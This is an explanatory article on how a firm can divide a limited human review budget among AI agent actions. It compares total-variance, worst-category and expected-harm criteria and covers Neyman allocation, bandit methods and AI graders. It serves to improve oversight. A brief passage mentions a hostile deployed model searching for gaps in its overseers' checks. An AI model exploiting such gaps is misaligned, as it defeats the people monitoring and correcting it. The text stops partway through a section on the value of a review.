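# Average-case and worst-case criteria for spending a limited human oversight budget

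## What is being allocated, and three ways to score an allocation

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce or do, so that they can correct or stop it. AI systems work much faster than people can check. Suppose a firm's AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by running code, sending messages or moving money with little supervision) take 100,000 actions a day. If its staff can review only 1,000 of them, the firm has to decide which ones.

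Those 1,000 reviews are the firm's oversight budget, the fixed amount of human checking it has, which it could also count in reviewer hours. A review is one human check of one item. The item might be an action awaiting approval, a record to be audited afterwards, a safety test result, or a pair of answers that a person compares so that a model can learn which is better. An allocation is the rule that determines which items get reviews, or how many reviews each category gets. A category is any group of items that the firm measures or protects separately, such as all payments.

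Human review of one action in a hundred is generous by the standards of at least one large developer. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's automated monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many of those came from attacks that OpenAI had staged.

The firm would struggle to avoid the choice by testing its agents thoroughly before release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, since flexibility is the point of agents, and that reliable test coverage of multi-step behavior costs more than most deployers can pay. The firm could instead hire enough people to review everything, but agents would then lose much of their practical value, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The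 Oversight Fallacy*.

### What a review yields

A review can give the firm information, a corrected decision, deterrence, or all three at once. These are separate goals, because an allocation that serves one well can be nearly useless for another.

If the firm wants to know how often its agents fail, staff should pick actions at random, so that every action has a known chance of selection (its inclusion probability). Most of the actions they read will be fine. If the firm wants to catch failures, staff should read the 1,000 actions that look most dangerous, where they will find far more failures, perhaps 300. But because those actions were hand-picked, the firm can infer almost nothing from them about the other 99,000. An audit next week informs the firm about as well as a live check does, but it comes too late to stop a payment. Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology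 laboratory, distinguish auditing from monitoring for a similar reason: auditing reconstructs what an agent did, while monitoring during the work gives people a chance to step in.

Deterrence depends on what the reviewed party expects. A contractor who knows that nobody checks small refunds has little reason to be careful with them, however well the firm checks everything else.

The US Internal Revenue Service runs separate audit programs for separate goals. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency on how it selects tax returns. Each year it audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns, drawn from groups defined by income and tax credits, to estimate the gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. It also audits risky-looking returns to collect money, but excludes those audits from its estimate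 of how much individuals misreport. Critics dislike the random audits because they burden people who filed correctly. Random reviews at an AI firm create a milder version of this problem by using staff hours on actions that nobody doubted.

### Variance, and what more reviews can reduce

Each action gets a mark of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of all actions fails, the average mark is p. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the marks from p, which here equals p(1 − p). The standard deviation, σ, is its square root. At a failure rate of 5 percent, σ² is 0.0475 and σ is about 0.22.

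Staff estimate p by the share of failures among n randomly chosen actions. This estimate varies from sample to sample with variance σ²/n, because adding n independent marks multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 reviews and 0.7 points with 1,000. Reviewing ten times as many actions therefore removes about two thirds of the error, and halving the error takes four times as many reviews.

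This formula contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Even a firm that knew the failure rate was exactly 5 percent could not predict whether the next action would fail. The term σ² measures this variation, and reviews do not reduce it. The second is ignorance about the system, or epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the failure rate is 3 percent or 7 percent. Reviews do reduce this uncertainty, and σ²/n measures how much remains after n reviews. A category with more chance variation therefore needs more reviews to reach the same precision.

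In practice σ² often combines several sources of variation. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies firms that combine cheap AI predictions with costly human labels. Its variance term is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction. This includes real differences between respondents, inconsistency in each respondent's own answers, and errors by the AI. Ye and colleagues note that an allocation doesn't need to separate these, because the precision of an average depends only on their total. That is true for averages, but a firm deciding whether to retrain its reviewers or replace its model would need to separate them.

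The formula σ²/n leaves out uncertainty about whether tomorrow's agents will resemble today's and whether reviewers judge correctly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language-model personas stand in for human reviewers and label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The "pragmatic" persona marked 87 safe and the "cautious" one marked 45. If human reviewers differ even roughly that much, a bigger sample mostly gives a more precise estimate of one reviewer's opinion.

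When failures are rare, the reviews may not turn up even one. If a fraction p of actions fail, n independent random reviews all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so they find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one action in 1,000 fails, 1,000 reviews will find at least one failure with probability 63 percent. On more than a third of days, the staff would find nothing even though the agents failed about 100 times. This calculation holds only if the draws are independent. If failures cluster within sessions, 1,000 actions taken from ten long sessions are closer to ten independent draws than to 1,000.

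### The three criteria

Category k receives nₖ reviews, and its marks have variance σₖ². The nₖ add up to the fixed budget of 1,000 reviews.

The total-uncertainty criterion picks the allocation with the smallest sum of variances across the category estimates, with weights wₖ if some categories matter more than others:

minimize Σₖ wₖ σₖ² / nₖ

Ye and colleagues give a practical reason to care about this sum. Suppose the firm bases a decision on each estimate, such as how many support staff to schedule, and its loss changes smoothly as the estimate drifts from the truth. The loss curve is flat at the best decision, so a small error e adds roughly a constant times e² to the loss. For an unbiased estimate, the average of e² over possible samples is the variance. The weighted sum therefore approximates the total loss from acting on imperfect estimates, with wₖ representing how sharply the loss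 curves in category k. The argument is weaker for all-or-nothing decisions. If the firm suspends an agent once its failure rate passes 2 percent, an error in the estimate causes a loss only if it changes the decision.

The worst-category criterion looks only at the category with the least precise estimate:

minimize maxₖ σₖ² / nₖ

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, analyze this objective for a learner who divides a fixed number of samples among several groups. They point out that σₖ²/nₖ is, up to a constant, the squared width of a confidence interval (the range of values plausible given the data). The objective is therefore to narrow the widest interval, so a good estimate in one category cannot make up for a poor one in another. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) uses a family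 of objectives that links this criterion to total variance through an adjustable exponent. At an exponent of 1 the objective is total variance, and as the exponent grows the largest variance dominates.

The expected-harm criterion concerns what happens to the firm and its customers. It adds up, over the possible outcomes o, the probability of each outcome times its damage:

minimize Σₒ P(o) · D(o)

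The allocation affects the score through P(o), because reviews stop some bad outcomes. Turan's score for a guard, a program that decides which agent actions a person must approve, has this form. It assigns a penalty of 50 for letting a catastrophic action through, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe action. Turan acknowledges choosing the 50-to-1 ratio and that a milder ratio would change which policy has the lowest penalty. This criterion requires someone to supply damages and probabilities. The variance criteria don't use damages unless someone puts them into the weights.

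To see the criteria disagree, divide the firm's day into three categories, with invented figures:

| Category | Actions a day | Failure rate | σ² | Damage per failure (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits | 80,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 1 |
| Customer messages | 19,000 | 5% | 0.0475 | 10 |
| Payments | 1,000 | 1% | 0.0099 | 2,000 |

Assume that staff choose at random within each category, that they review an action before it takes effect, that they catch every failure they look at, and that the categories carry equal weight. With no reviews at all, the expected damage is 45,500 dollars a day. Here is how three ways of splitting the 1,000 reviews score, with lower figures better in every column:

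| Edits / messages / payments | Sum of variances (× 10⁻⁴) | Largest variance (× 10⁻⁴) | Expected harm (dollars a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 300 / 100 | 5.24 | 2.67 | 43,230 |
| 750 / 200 / 50 | 6.49 | 2.38 | 44,250 |
| 100 / 100 / 800 | 20.87 | 16.00 | 29,430 |

Each split comes first in one column, though none is the best possible under its criterion, since they are round numbers. The payment-heavy split prevents seven times as much damage as the 600 / 300 / 100 split by putting 800 reviews into the category where the agents fail least often. But it leaves the firm with quite a poor estimate for code edits, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

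### High uncertainty is not high harm

The criteria disagree here because, in this firm, the type of action with higher expected harm has lower uncertainty. The expected damage is 20 dollars for an average payment and 20 cents for an average code edit, but the variance for edits is sixteen times the variance for payments.

An agent that fails every time has σ² = 0, so the firm has nothing left to learn about its failure rate, even though it has many failures to prevent. An agent that fails half the time has σ² = 0.25, the largest variance a failure rate can produce, even if each failure is as minor as a misplaced comma.

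People confuse the two quantities because "send the uncertain cases to a human" sounds like a safety rule. Henderson and colleagues used historical random audits to compare several ways of choosing tax returns, including one that gives extra priority to returns where the model's predictions are most variable. Because the model's errors were uneven across incomes, this method picked more high earners, but it did not bring in more money. They note that the difficulty of measuring high incomes may have contributed, so the result suggests caution but does not establish a general rule.

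The same gap appears in individual cases. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a way of ranking cases by how much a human reader's answer should improve the decision. It distinguishes this goal from improving the prediction or flagging cases where the model is unsure. If the firm would block a payment whatever the reviewer said, reviewing it avoids no loss, however unsure the model is.

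Uncertainty is still relevant to harm. The expected-harm figures above depend on failure rates that the firm would have to learn, and for a category with no history it has no failure rate to multiply by the damage.

### Four things people call the worst case

"The worst case" has at least four meanings, and the worst-category criterion uses only the mildest, so on its own it isn't the right choice for people who worry about disasters.

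The worst-measured category is the one the firm knows least about, and identifying it requires no pessimistic assumptions about the world. Under the 600 / 300 / 100 split, it is code edits, where a failure costs a dollar.

An allocation can also be scored by how it does in the worst state of the world consistent with the evidence. Say staff review 100 payments and find one failure. The true rate could still plausibly be 5 percent, and a cautious firm might plan as though it were. Decision theorists have more than one rule for doing so, and the rules can disagree on the same evidence. Suppose that processing a payment by hand costs 70 dollars more than leaving it to the agents. After losses from failures, the agents save a net 50 dollars per payment at a 1 percent failure rate and lose 30 at 5 percent. Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, which is hand processing, since zero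 beats a loss of 30. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the true state. Using the agents risks a regret of 30 dollars and hand processing risks 50, so this rule picks the agents.

Both rules also need a list of possible states, and the list may be incomplete. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual state for whatever the planner failed to list, and assumes only that the payoffs in that state lie within a specified set. Its weighted version of maximin sometimes violates the paper's own conditions for reasonable choice, so the paper continues with expected welfare and minimax regret.

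An opponent's choice is worse than an unlucky state because it depends on the allocation. A thief who learns which categories get few reviews will target them, and a clean record in those categories is then poor evidence that they will stay clean.

Last, there is the single most damaging event, such as an agent emptying the company's bank account. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing it, then by the at-least-one formula it happens on 63 percent of days, while 1,000 random reviews have about a 1 percent chance of including it. *Tail Scale* applies the same arithmetic to slow websites. In its example, each server is slow one time in a hundred, so a page that needs forty of them is slow about a third of the time, although every server looks healthy on its own. Neither variance criterion gives the emptied account any special weight, and its variance as a yes-or-no mark is tiny.

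Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have debated why people plan for the worst case and found several separate reasons. One is that something is optimizing against you. It then doesn't help that only a few actions would be disastrous, because the opponent is looking for those few. Another is that most of the possibilities are bad, even though nobody is choosing among them with ill intent. The proportion then matters a great deal. If half the models that a training process might produce were safe, a developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The first reason applies to a hostile model in use, which searches for gaps in its overseers' checks, but not to the training process that produced it, which did not search for hostile models.

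Other reasons don't require believing that things will go badly. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message because a design that survives that assumption also survives milder conditions. Someone who expects success may still prepare for unexpectedly bad circumstances, since extra effort changes little where things would have gone well anyway. And a plan with a hundred unlikely ways to fail may deserve work on each of them. So the objection "that's far-fetched" applies to only some of these reasons. It is fair against a forecast about ordinary coding mistakes, but not against the cryptographer's assumption, which doesn't depend on an eavesdropper being likely.

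Researchers who replied to this list disagreed about how workable worst-case standards are. Some find the worst case simpler to analyze than an average. Others object that good predictions under worst-case assumptions are impossible in machine learning, though low regret may still be a sensible aim. An allocation that keeps every category's variance below some limit also keeps the average below it, because an average can't exceed the maximum. But minimizing the maximum can make the average worse, as the 750 / 200 / 50 split does.

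The most practical reply, from the security side, was that good security work requires adjusting the probabilities for a possible attacker, not assuming the worst. An improper refund that happens by accident once in a million refunds will become more common once a thief learns that nobody reads refunds under 50 dollars.

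## Dividing reviews among categories to measure failure rates

The round-number splits of the firm's 1,000 reviews were close to the best for their criteria. The 600 / 300 / 100 split was within 2 percent of the smallest possible sum of variances, and the 750 / 200 / 50 split was 9 percent above the smallest possible maximum. A few lines of algebra give the exact best splits when the goal is to measure failure rates from random reviews within each category.

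### From a criterion to a split

The adjustable exponent in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, which links the total-uncertainty and worst-category criteria, is the p of a p-norm. Write vₖ = σₖ²/nₖ for the variance of the estimate in category k. The p-norm of the variances is

(v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + v₃ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Here p is an exponent of at least 1, and q stands for the failure rate from here on. Setting p = 1 gives the total-uncertainty criterion, and letting p go to infinity gives the worst-category criterion.

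The outer power 1/p doesn't affect which split is best, so for any finite p the firm can minimize the sum of σₖ^(2p) / nₖᵖ. One more review in category k lowers that sum by about

p · σₖ^(2p) / nₖ^(p+1)

At the best split this quantity has to be the same in every category. If it were larger in one, the firm could gain by moving a review there. Setting the quantities equal and solving for nₖ gives

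nₖ ∝ σₖ^(2p/(p+1))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the proportions into counts, divide each category's term by the sum of the terms and multiply by the total number of reviews.

At p = 1 the exponent 2p/(p+1) is also 1, so the firm allocates reviews in proportion to σ. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who set it out in 1934. The exponent is 4/3 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows, so under the worst-category criterion the firm allocates reviews in proportion to σ². This result can also be derived without the formula. If one category's estimate had a larger variance than the rest, the firm could lower the maximum by moving a review there from a better-measured category. The maximum is therefore lowest when all the σₖ²/nₖ are equal, which requires nₖ ∝ σₖ².

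Neyman allocation leaves each category's estimate with a variance proportional to the category's σ, so noisier categories are still measured somewhat less precisely. Because reviews have diminishing returns, shifting more of them to the noisier categories to narrow that gap would lose more precision in the other categories than it gained.

These formulas rarely produce whole numbers. For the sum of variances, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that always giving the next review to the category where it would reduce variance the most produces the best whole-number split at every budget. If a category has n reviews, one more lowers the variance of its estimate by σ²/(n(n+1)). The United States uses the same arithmetic to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

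### One example, worked through

Suppose the firm's agents fail on 1 percent of payments, 10 percent of travel bookings and 50 percent of research summaries. The variances σ² = q(1 − q) are 0.0099, 0.09 and 0.25, and the standard deviations are 0.0995, 0.3 and 0.5.

For the total-uncertainty criterion, the standard deviations add up to 0.8995. Payments get 0.0995/0.8995 of the 1,000 reviews, or about 111, while bookings get 334 and summaries 556. (Rounding brings the total to 1,001; the one-at-a-time procedure ends at 111, 333 and 556.) For the worst-category criterion, the variances add up to 0.3499. Dividing each variance by that sum gives payments about 28 reviews, bookings 257 and summaries 714.

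| Split | Payments | Bookings | Summaries | Sum of variances (× 10⁻⁴) | Largest variance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 333 | 333 | 333 | 10.50 | 7.50 |
| Total uncertainty (p = 1) | 111 | 334 | 556 | 8.09 | 4.50 |
| In between (p = 2) | 72 | 312 | 616 | 8.32 | 4.06 |
| Worst category (p = ∞) | 28 | 257 | 714 | 10.50 | 3.50 |

The even split and the worst-category split always have the same total variance. With N reviews and K categories, an even split gives each category N/K reviews, so the variances add up to K(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/N. The worst-category split gives each of the K categories a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/N, which adds up to the same total. A firm that moves from an even split to the worst-category split therefore does not reduce its average variance. Its estimates become less precise for the categories it measured well and more precise for the one it measured badly.

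The p = 2 row is a compromise, with a sum only 3 percent above the minimum and a largest variance 10 percent below the one under Neyman allocation.

Measured by the sum, the even split here is 30 percent worse than the best split, so it would take about 1,300 evenly split reviews to match 1,000 well-placed ones. This example is a favorable case for optimizing the split. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) calculates that in an experiment with two groups, the even split has 11 percent more variance than the best split when one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, and 4 percent more when it is one and a half times the other's.

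For failure rates the gap is often smaller still, because σ varies little over most of the range. It is 0.3 at a failure rate of 10 percent, 0.5 at 50 percent and 0.3 at 90 percent. If every category fails between 10 and 90 percent of the time, the even split's total is at most 7 percent above the best possible total, for any number of categories. A firm in that position can split its reviews evenly and put its effort into something else, unless it cares about the largest variance. In the table, the largest variance under the even split is more than twice as large as under the worst-category split.

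A firm that knows nothing about its categories also has a more principled reason to start with an even split. Yamin shows that, with two groups, this split minimizes the variance in the worst case, where both groups are as noisy as they can be. With no data, it also minimizes the largest possible regret.

### Weights, costs and a rare danger

Suppose now that categories differ in importance, with weights wₖ, and that a review in category k costs cₖ in money or reviewer time. Repeating the derivation with the drop per unit of cost gives the rule that Ye and colleagues use:

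nₖ ∝ σₖ √(wₖ/cₖ)

If payments take four times as long to check as anything else, they get half as many reviews, relative to the other categories, as they otherwise would. With a budget of 1,000 time units, the split becomes about 50 payments, 300 bookings and 500 summaries. Under the worst-category criterion with weights, nₖ ∝ wₖσₖ². Review time does not affect these proportions because the criterion requires equal weighted variances across all categories, including slow ones. With the same slow payment checks, the split would be 26 payments, 237 bookings and 659 summaries, about 8 percent fewer reviews in every category than if payments took no longer to check than the rest.

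The firm can also use weights when it wants one overall failure rate. An error in a category's estimated rate changes the overall estimate in proportion to the category's share of all actions, sₖ. Each category's variance therefore gets weight sₖ², and the firm should divide reviews in proportion to sₖσₖ.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence, then repeatedly drew samples for checking, with the answer key standing in for human reviewers. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when checks were split evenly across groups, 2.46 points when they were allocated in proportion to group size, and 2.41 points under Neyman allocation with the true variances. The even split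 wasted checks on some very small groups. Nearly all the improvement came from using group sizes, which the firm would know without any checking, rather than variances.

The firm may also want to estimate the damage its agents do. If a failed payment is 100 times as harmful as a failed booking or summary, and the three categories have equal numbers of actions, an error of one percentage point in the payment failure rate throws the damage estimate off by 100 times as much as the same error in either of the other rates. Variance is in squared units, so payments get a weight of 100², or 10,000, and the formula takes the square root, which is 100. The terms for payments, bookings and summaries are then 9.95, 0.3 and 0.5, so the 1,000 reviews are divided into about 926 for payments, 28 for bookings and 47 for summaries.

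An easy mistake here is to enter the weight as 100, which would give payments only 554 reviews. That allocation is right if a squared error in the payment rate costs the firm 100 times as much as a squared error elsewhere, perhaps because of how the firm sets staffing.

The plain worst-category rule gives payments 28 reviews because rare failures have a small variance. There is a 75 percent chance that none of the 28 reviewed payments will be a failure. The resulting damage estimate has about thirty times the variance of the estimate from the harm-weighted split.

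Adding the same harm weights to the worst-category rule shifts too many reviews to payments, which would get 997, leaving about one for bookings and two or three for summaries. The firm could instead equalize the error in each failure rate relative to the rate itself, so that an error of half a point on a 1 percent rate counts as much as an error of 25 points on a 50 percent rate. Payments would then get about 908 reviews, bookings 83 and summaries 9, which reverses the plain worst-category order without using harm weights. Which category is worst measured depends heavily on whether error is expressed in percentage points, as in the plain rule, or relative to the failure rate.

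### When nobody knows the variances

Each of these rules takes σₖ as an input. For yes-or-no marks, σₖ depends on the failure rate, so the firm would have to know that rate to decide how to measure it.

A rough guess at the failure rates can keep the sum of variances close to its minimum. Suppose the firm believes that payments fail 2 percent of the time when the true rate is 1 percent. Neyman allocation based on that belief gives payments 149 reviews instead of 111, and the sum of variances ends up 1.2 percent above the minimum. The same mistake has a larger effect on the worst-category split, where it raises the largest variance by 2.8 percent.

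The firm can also learn the variances as it goes. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced methods for the worst-category criterion that use an optimistic estimate of each variance, meaning one near the top of the range that the data allow. Variance-UCB, from *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, extends the idea to every p. ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.) In the firm's terms it works like this:

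1. Staff review a few random actions in every category.
2. For each category, they compute the standard deviation of the marks so far and add a margin for error. One version of the margin is ĉ√(3 log T / nₖ), where T is the total budget, log is the natural logarithm and ĉ is a constant at least as large as σₖ.
3. They raise the result to the power 2p/(p+1) and divide it by nₖ.
4. They review one random action from the category with the highest score, update its figures, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

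If this loop used the true σₖ with no margin, it would keep the ratio of σₖ^(2p/(p+1)) to nₖ equal across categories, which is the ideal split. The margin keeps categories with few reviews from being neglected. A category with a low measured standard deviation after five reviews still has a wide margin, so its score stays high and staff return to it. As reviews accumulate, the margin shrinks and the category gets only the reviews its variance justifies.

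That protection makes the split less efficient at realistic budgets. Suppose that in the three-category example the measured standard deviations are exactly right throughout, and ĉ is 0.5, the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no mark can have. With p = 1, the 1,000 reviews end up divided into about 201, 330 and 469, which is much closer to even than the ideal split. Even at the end, the margin for payments is larger than that category's standard deviation. The sum of variances is 6 percent above the ideal, compared with 30 percent for the even split. With p = ∞, the reviews end up divided into about 137, 297 and 565, and the largest variance is 26 percent above its ideal.

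The difference between 6 and 26 percent reflects a general pattern. The sum is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the split raises it only roughly in proportion to the square of that error. The maximum has a kink there, so as soon as the worst category gets too few reviews, its variance rises in direct proportion to the shortfall.

The guarantees for Variance-UCB show the same thing. They concern relative excess error, which is how far the method's score exceeds the ideal split's score, as a fraction of the ideal score. This error shrinks at about log T/T for finite p, and at about √(log T/T) for the worst category. Going from T = 1,000 reviews to 100,000 divides the first expression by 60 but the second by only about 8. The relative excess error of an even split does not shrink toward zero, because its proportions stay wrong however many reviews the firm adds.

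These results concern large budgets and have large constants. With ĉ at 0.5, the leading term of the guarantee for the sum drops below the even split's 30 percent excess only at around 100,000 reviews. The calculation above suggests that the method may do well with far fewer reviews, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A limit on the worst-category criterion

Aznag and colleagues proved in 2026 that, in general, no method can escape the slow rate for the worst category if it doesn't depend on how the categories are labeled. With d categories and T reviews, the relative excess error of any such method is at least of order √(d/T) in the least favorable situation within a small neighborhood of the true variances. This matches the guarantee for Variance-UCB up to a factor of √(log T) when the variance is reasonably spread across categories. When one category has nearly all of the variance,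 there is a gap between the two results, which better analysis of the algorithms might close.

The bound depends on two other quantities. The first measures how unevenly the variance is spread across categories. If only one category is noisy, the problem is easy, because a few reviews of each of the other categories are enough to show that they need no more. The second, called variance local curvature, measures how quickly data can distinguish one variance from a slightly different one. Low curvature means slower learning and a higher lower bound on the error.

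For yes-or-no marks, their general formula gives a curvature of σ²/(2(1 − 4σ²)), which falls toward zero as failures become rare. When a failure rate falls from 1 percent to half a percent, the variance halves and so does the ideal number of reviews, yet the firm can hardly tell the two rates apart from 100 reviews. When a rate moves from 50 to 49 percent, the variance hardly changes, so missing the change matters little. The category with rare failures needs the fewest reviews once the firm knows its failure rate, but it is the hardest to learn about. In the three-category example, payments contribute more to the bound than bookings do, even though the ideal worst-category split gives payments only 28 reviews.

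### Clean early samples

Neyman's formula can misallocate reviews when failures are rare and the standard deviations come from a small pilot. If the pilot contains no failures in a category, the estimated σ is zero and the formula assigns that category no further reviews. Yamin gives the probability that M yes-or-no marks all agree as qᴹ + (1 − q)ᴹ. With ten pilot reviews, that is 90 percent for payments and 0.2 percent for summaries, so the firm would very likely stop reviewing payments, where failures are rare.

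In the remaining 10 percent of cases, payments get too many of the later reviews. If one of ten payments fails, the estimated standard deviation is 0.32, and payments get about 28 percent of those reviews instead of 11 percent.

In Yamin's simulations, which were based on four field experiments, this shortcut had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings when the pilot had 30 observations, because it sometimes left a group with no observations. Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that a small pilot can leave the shortcut less precise than an even split, even when the main sample is very large. This happens when the groups are about equally variable, so an uneven split has little to gain, or when outcomes have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis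 of 3, while a yes-or-no mark for a failure that occurs 1 percent of the time has a kurtosis of about 98.

With an upper-confidence margin, a category whose early reviews show no failures still gets some later reviews. But Carpentier and colleagues found a problem that margins don't remove. For normally distributed outcomes, the sample average and sample variance are independent, so a variance that is too low by chance is no evidence that the average is wrong. The two are linked when outcomes can take only two values. If a category's true failure rate is 50 percent but the early reviews show 20 percent, the measured variance is also too low, and the method sends fewer reviews to a category whose estimate is wrong. If the early reviews show 50 percent, the measured variance is high and the category gets more reviews than it needs. In their experiments, the regret of one such method stayed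 flat for normal outcomes as the gap between the variances grew, but rose when one of the groups had two-valued outcomes.

Most remedies keep the estimated variance above zero. Choi and colleagues combine a pilot of ten per group with a pseudo-count, a small number of imaginary observations added to the data. For example, adding half a failure and half a success to ten clean payments gives an estimated failure rate of 4.5 percent and a standard deviation of 0.21. That is twice the true value, but overestimating is the safer error. A firm can also guarantee every category a minimum number of reviews.

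Yamin criticizes a fixed minimum share as blunt because it stays in force even after the data have made it unnecessary, and proposes using a confidence interval for each standard deviation instead. With two groups, the rule applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the intervals. Ten reviews with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent, and so with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.44, and the rule uses the midpoint, 0.22. After a small pilot, all the intervals are wide, so the split stays nearly even. It moves toward Neyman's as data accumulate. In the simulations, this rule's average loss never exceeded the even split's by more than 0.09 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, Yamin suggests a pilot of about 100 observations for an experiment with 1,000.

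Morikawa and colleagues' method keeps a probability distribution over each category's variance, which is wide when the category has had few reviews. Before every review, it randomly draws one variance per category from these distributions and applies the one-at-a-time procedure to those values. A category whose early reviews found no failures will therefore sometimes draw a high variance and be reviewed again. They replayed the method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with human labels, divided into five groups by a model's confidence. Its squared error was 7 to 14 percent lower than that of an even split. Shortcuts that relied on a small pilot sample sometimes did more than ten times worse than they should have.

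Another option is to skip the pilot and predict the variances from data that is easier to collect. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a second model answer every test question ten times, then uses the spread of those answers both to form the groups and as a proxy for σ. This avoids the clean-start problem because the split doesn't depend on the human labels. However, it works only as well as the predictions, which can be poor. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), allocating labels by predicted variance lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems under evaluation, with effects ranging from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. A firm that can't check its predictions would risk a larger error for a gain that is often modest on yes-or-no marks.

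### Letting an AI system answer first

Reviews go further if an AI grader has already marked every action. Suppose the grader marks all 100,000 actions in a day and staff mark a random few of the same ones. Ye and colleagues estimate the failure rate from both, using a method called prediction-powered inference:

human average on the reviewed actions + λ × (AI average on all actions − AI average on the reviewed actions)

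The bracketed term corrects for an unlucky sample. If the reviewed actions have a higher rate of AI-flagged failures than the day as a whole, the term is negative and lowers the estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the correction. If the AI grader is useless, λ is 0 and the estimate is the plain human average.

With plenty of AI marks, the variance of this estimate is A/n, where A is the variance of the difference between the human mark and λ times the AI mark, with λ chosen to minimize it. Ye and colleagues call A the rectification difficulty. If human and AI marks vary about equally and have a correlation of 0.5, A is 25 percent below σ². The earlier results hold with A in place of σ², so the ideal split is nₖ ∝ √(wₖAₖ/cₖ). Since nobody knows A or λ beforehand, their method starts with three human labels per question, then repeatedly labels the question with the highest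 optimistic estimate of wA/(cn²), re-estimating λ each time. For equal weights and costs, this score is the square of the Variance-UCB score at p = 1.

The first test used synthetic data with 100 questions that differed widely in difficulty. With 2,000 labels, the method's weighted sum of variances was 3.4 percent above that of an allocation computed with every A known in advance, compared with 36.4 percent for a uniform allocation with the same AI correction. The method matched the uniform allocation's accuracy with up to 22.7 percent fewer human labels.

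The test on real data used 68 multiple-choice survey questions. Between 651 and 2,058 people had answered each question, and GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers by acting as their "digital twin." The saving was at most 4.5 percent over uniform allocation, and at most 6.9 percent over uniform allocation without any AI correction.

Part of the explanation is that there was little to save, since uniform allocation was only about 10 percent worse than the ideal. Difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across the questions, but the ideal split depends on its square root, which varies less. The AI predictions also contributed nothing on 26 of the questions, where λ was 0. The model predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of these, and its predictions ran opposite to the human answers on the other five. Accounting for the AI's errors also hardly changed where the labels should go,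 as an ideal split based only on the variation in human answers would have been just 0.24 percent worse.

In Ye and colleagues' tests on real survey data, uniform allocation had the lower error below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. They traced this mainly to the 25 yes-or-no questions. When a question's running average drifted toward 0 or 1, its estimated variance fell, and the adaptive method moved on to other questions while the estimate was still wrong. Drawing fresh labels for the final estimates, with the same number per question, removed most of the problem. Carpentier and colleagues had described this link between average and variance a decade earlier. The firm's pass-or-fail marks are also binary, so it should expect the same problem at small budgets when a category's first reviews happen to find no failures.

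The gains were larger when the ideal split was more uneven. When Ye and colleagues altered the survey data so that the hardest question was about 100 times as difficult as the easiest, the method's squared error was 18.4 percent lower than that of uniform allocation. Unequal importance weights alone produced gains of up to 15.4 percent. Uniform allocation performed better than the method when the difficulties were nearly equal.

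How the firm uses the AI marks also matters. Choi and colleagues studied a design that relies on them much more heavily, in which an AI judge decides whether each answer is correct and people label answers only to measure the judge's two error rates. The estimated accuracy is the judge's acceptance rate minus its rate of accepting wrong answers, divided by the difference between its rates of accepting right and wrong answers. If that difference is small, dividing by it magnifies every error. They had eight models judge one another, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On MMLU-Pro, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than plain random checking, even with unlimited free AI judgments. On a benchmark that combined text and images, none did.

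A judge's accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness here. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as not using it. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right just as often while giving the firm no information.

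## Ranking cases by the harm a review would prevent

A firm that wants to stop failures, and not only count them, has to choose individual actions to review before they take effect. For each waiting action, it can compare the damage it should expect if the system decides alone with the damage it should expect if the system decides after hearing from a reviewer. The difference is the value of the review, which decision theorists call the value of information:

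value of a review = expected loss if the system acts alone − expected loss if it acts after the review

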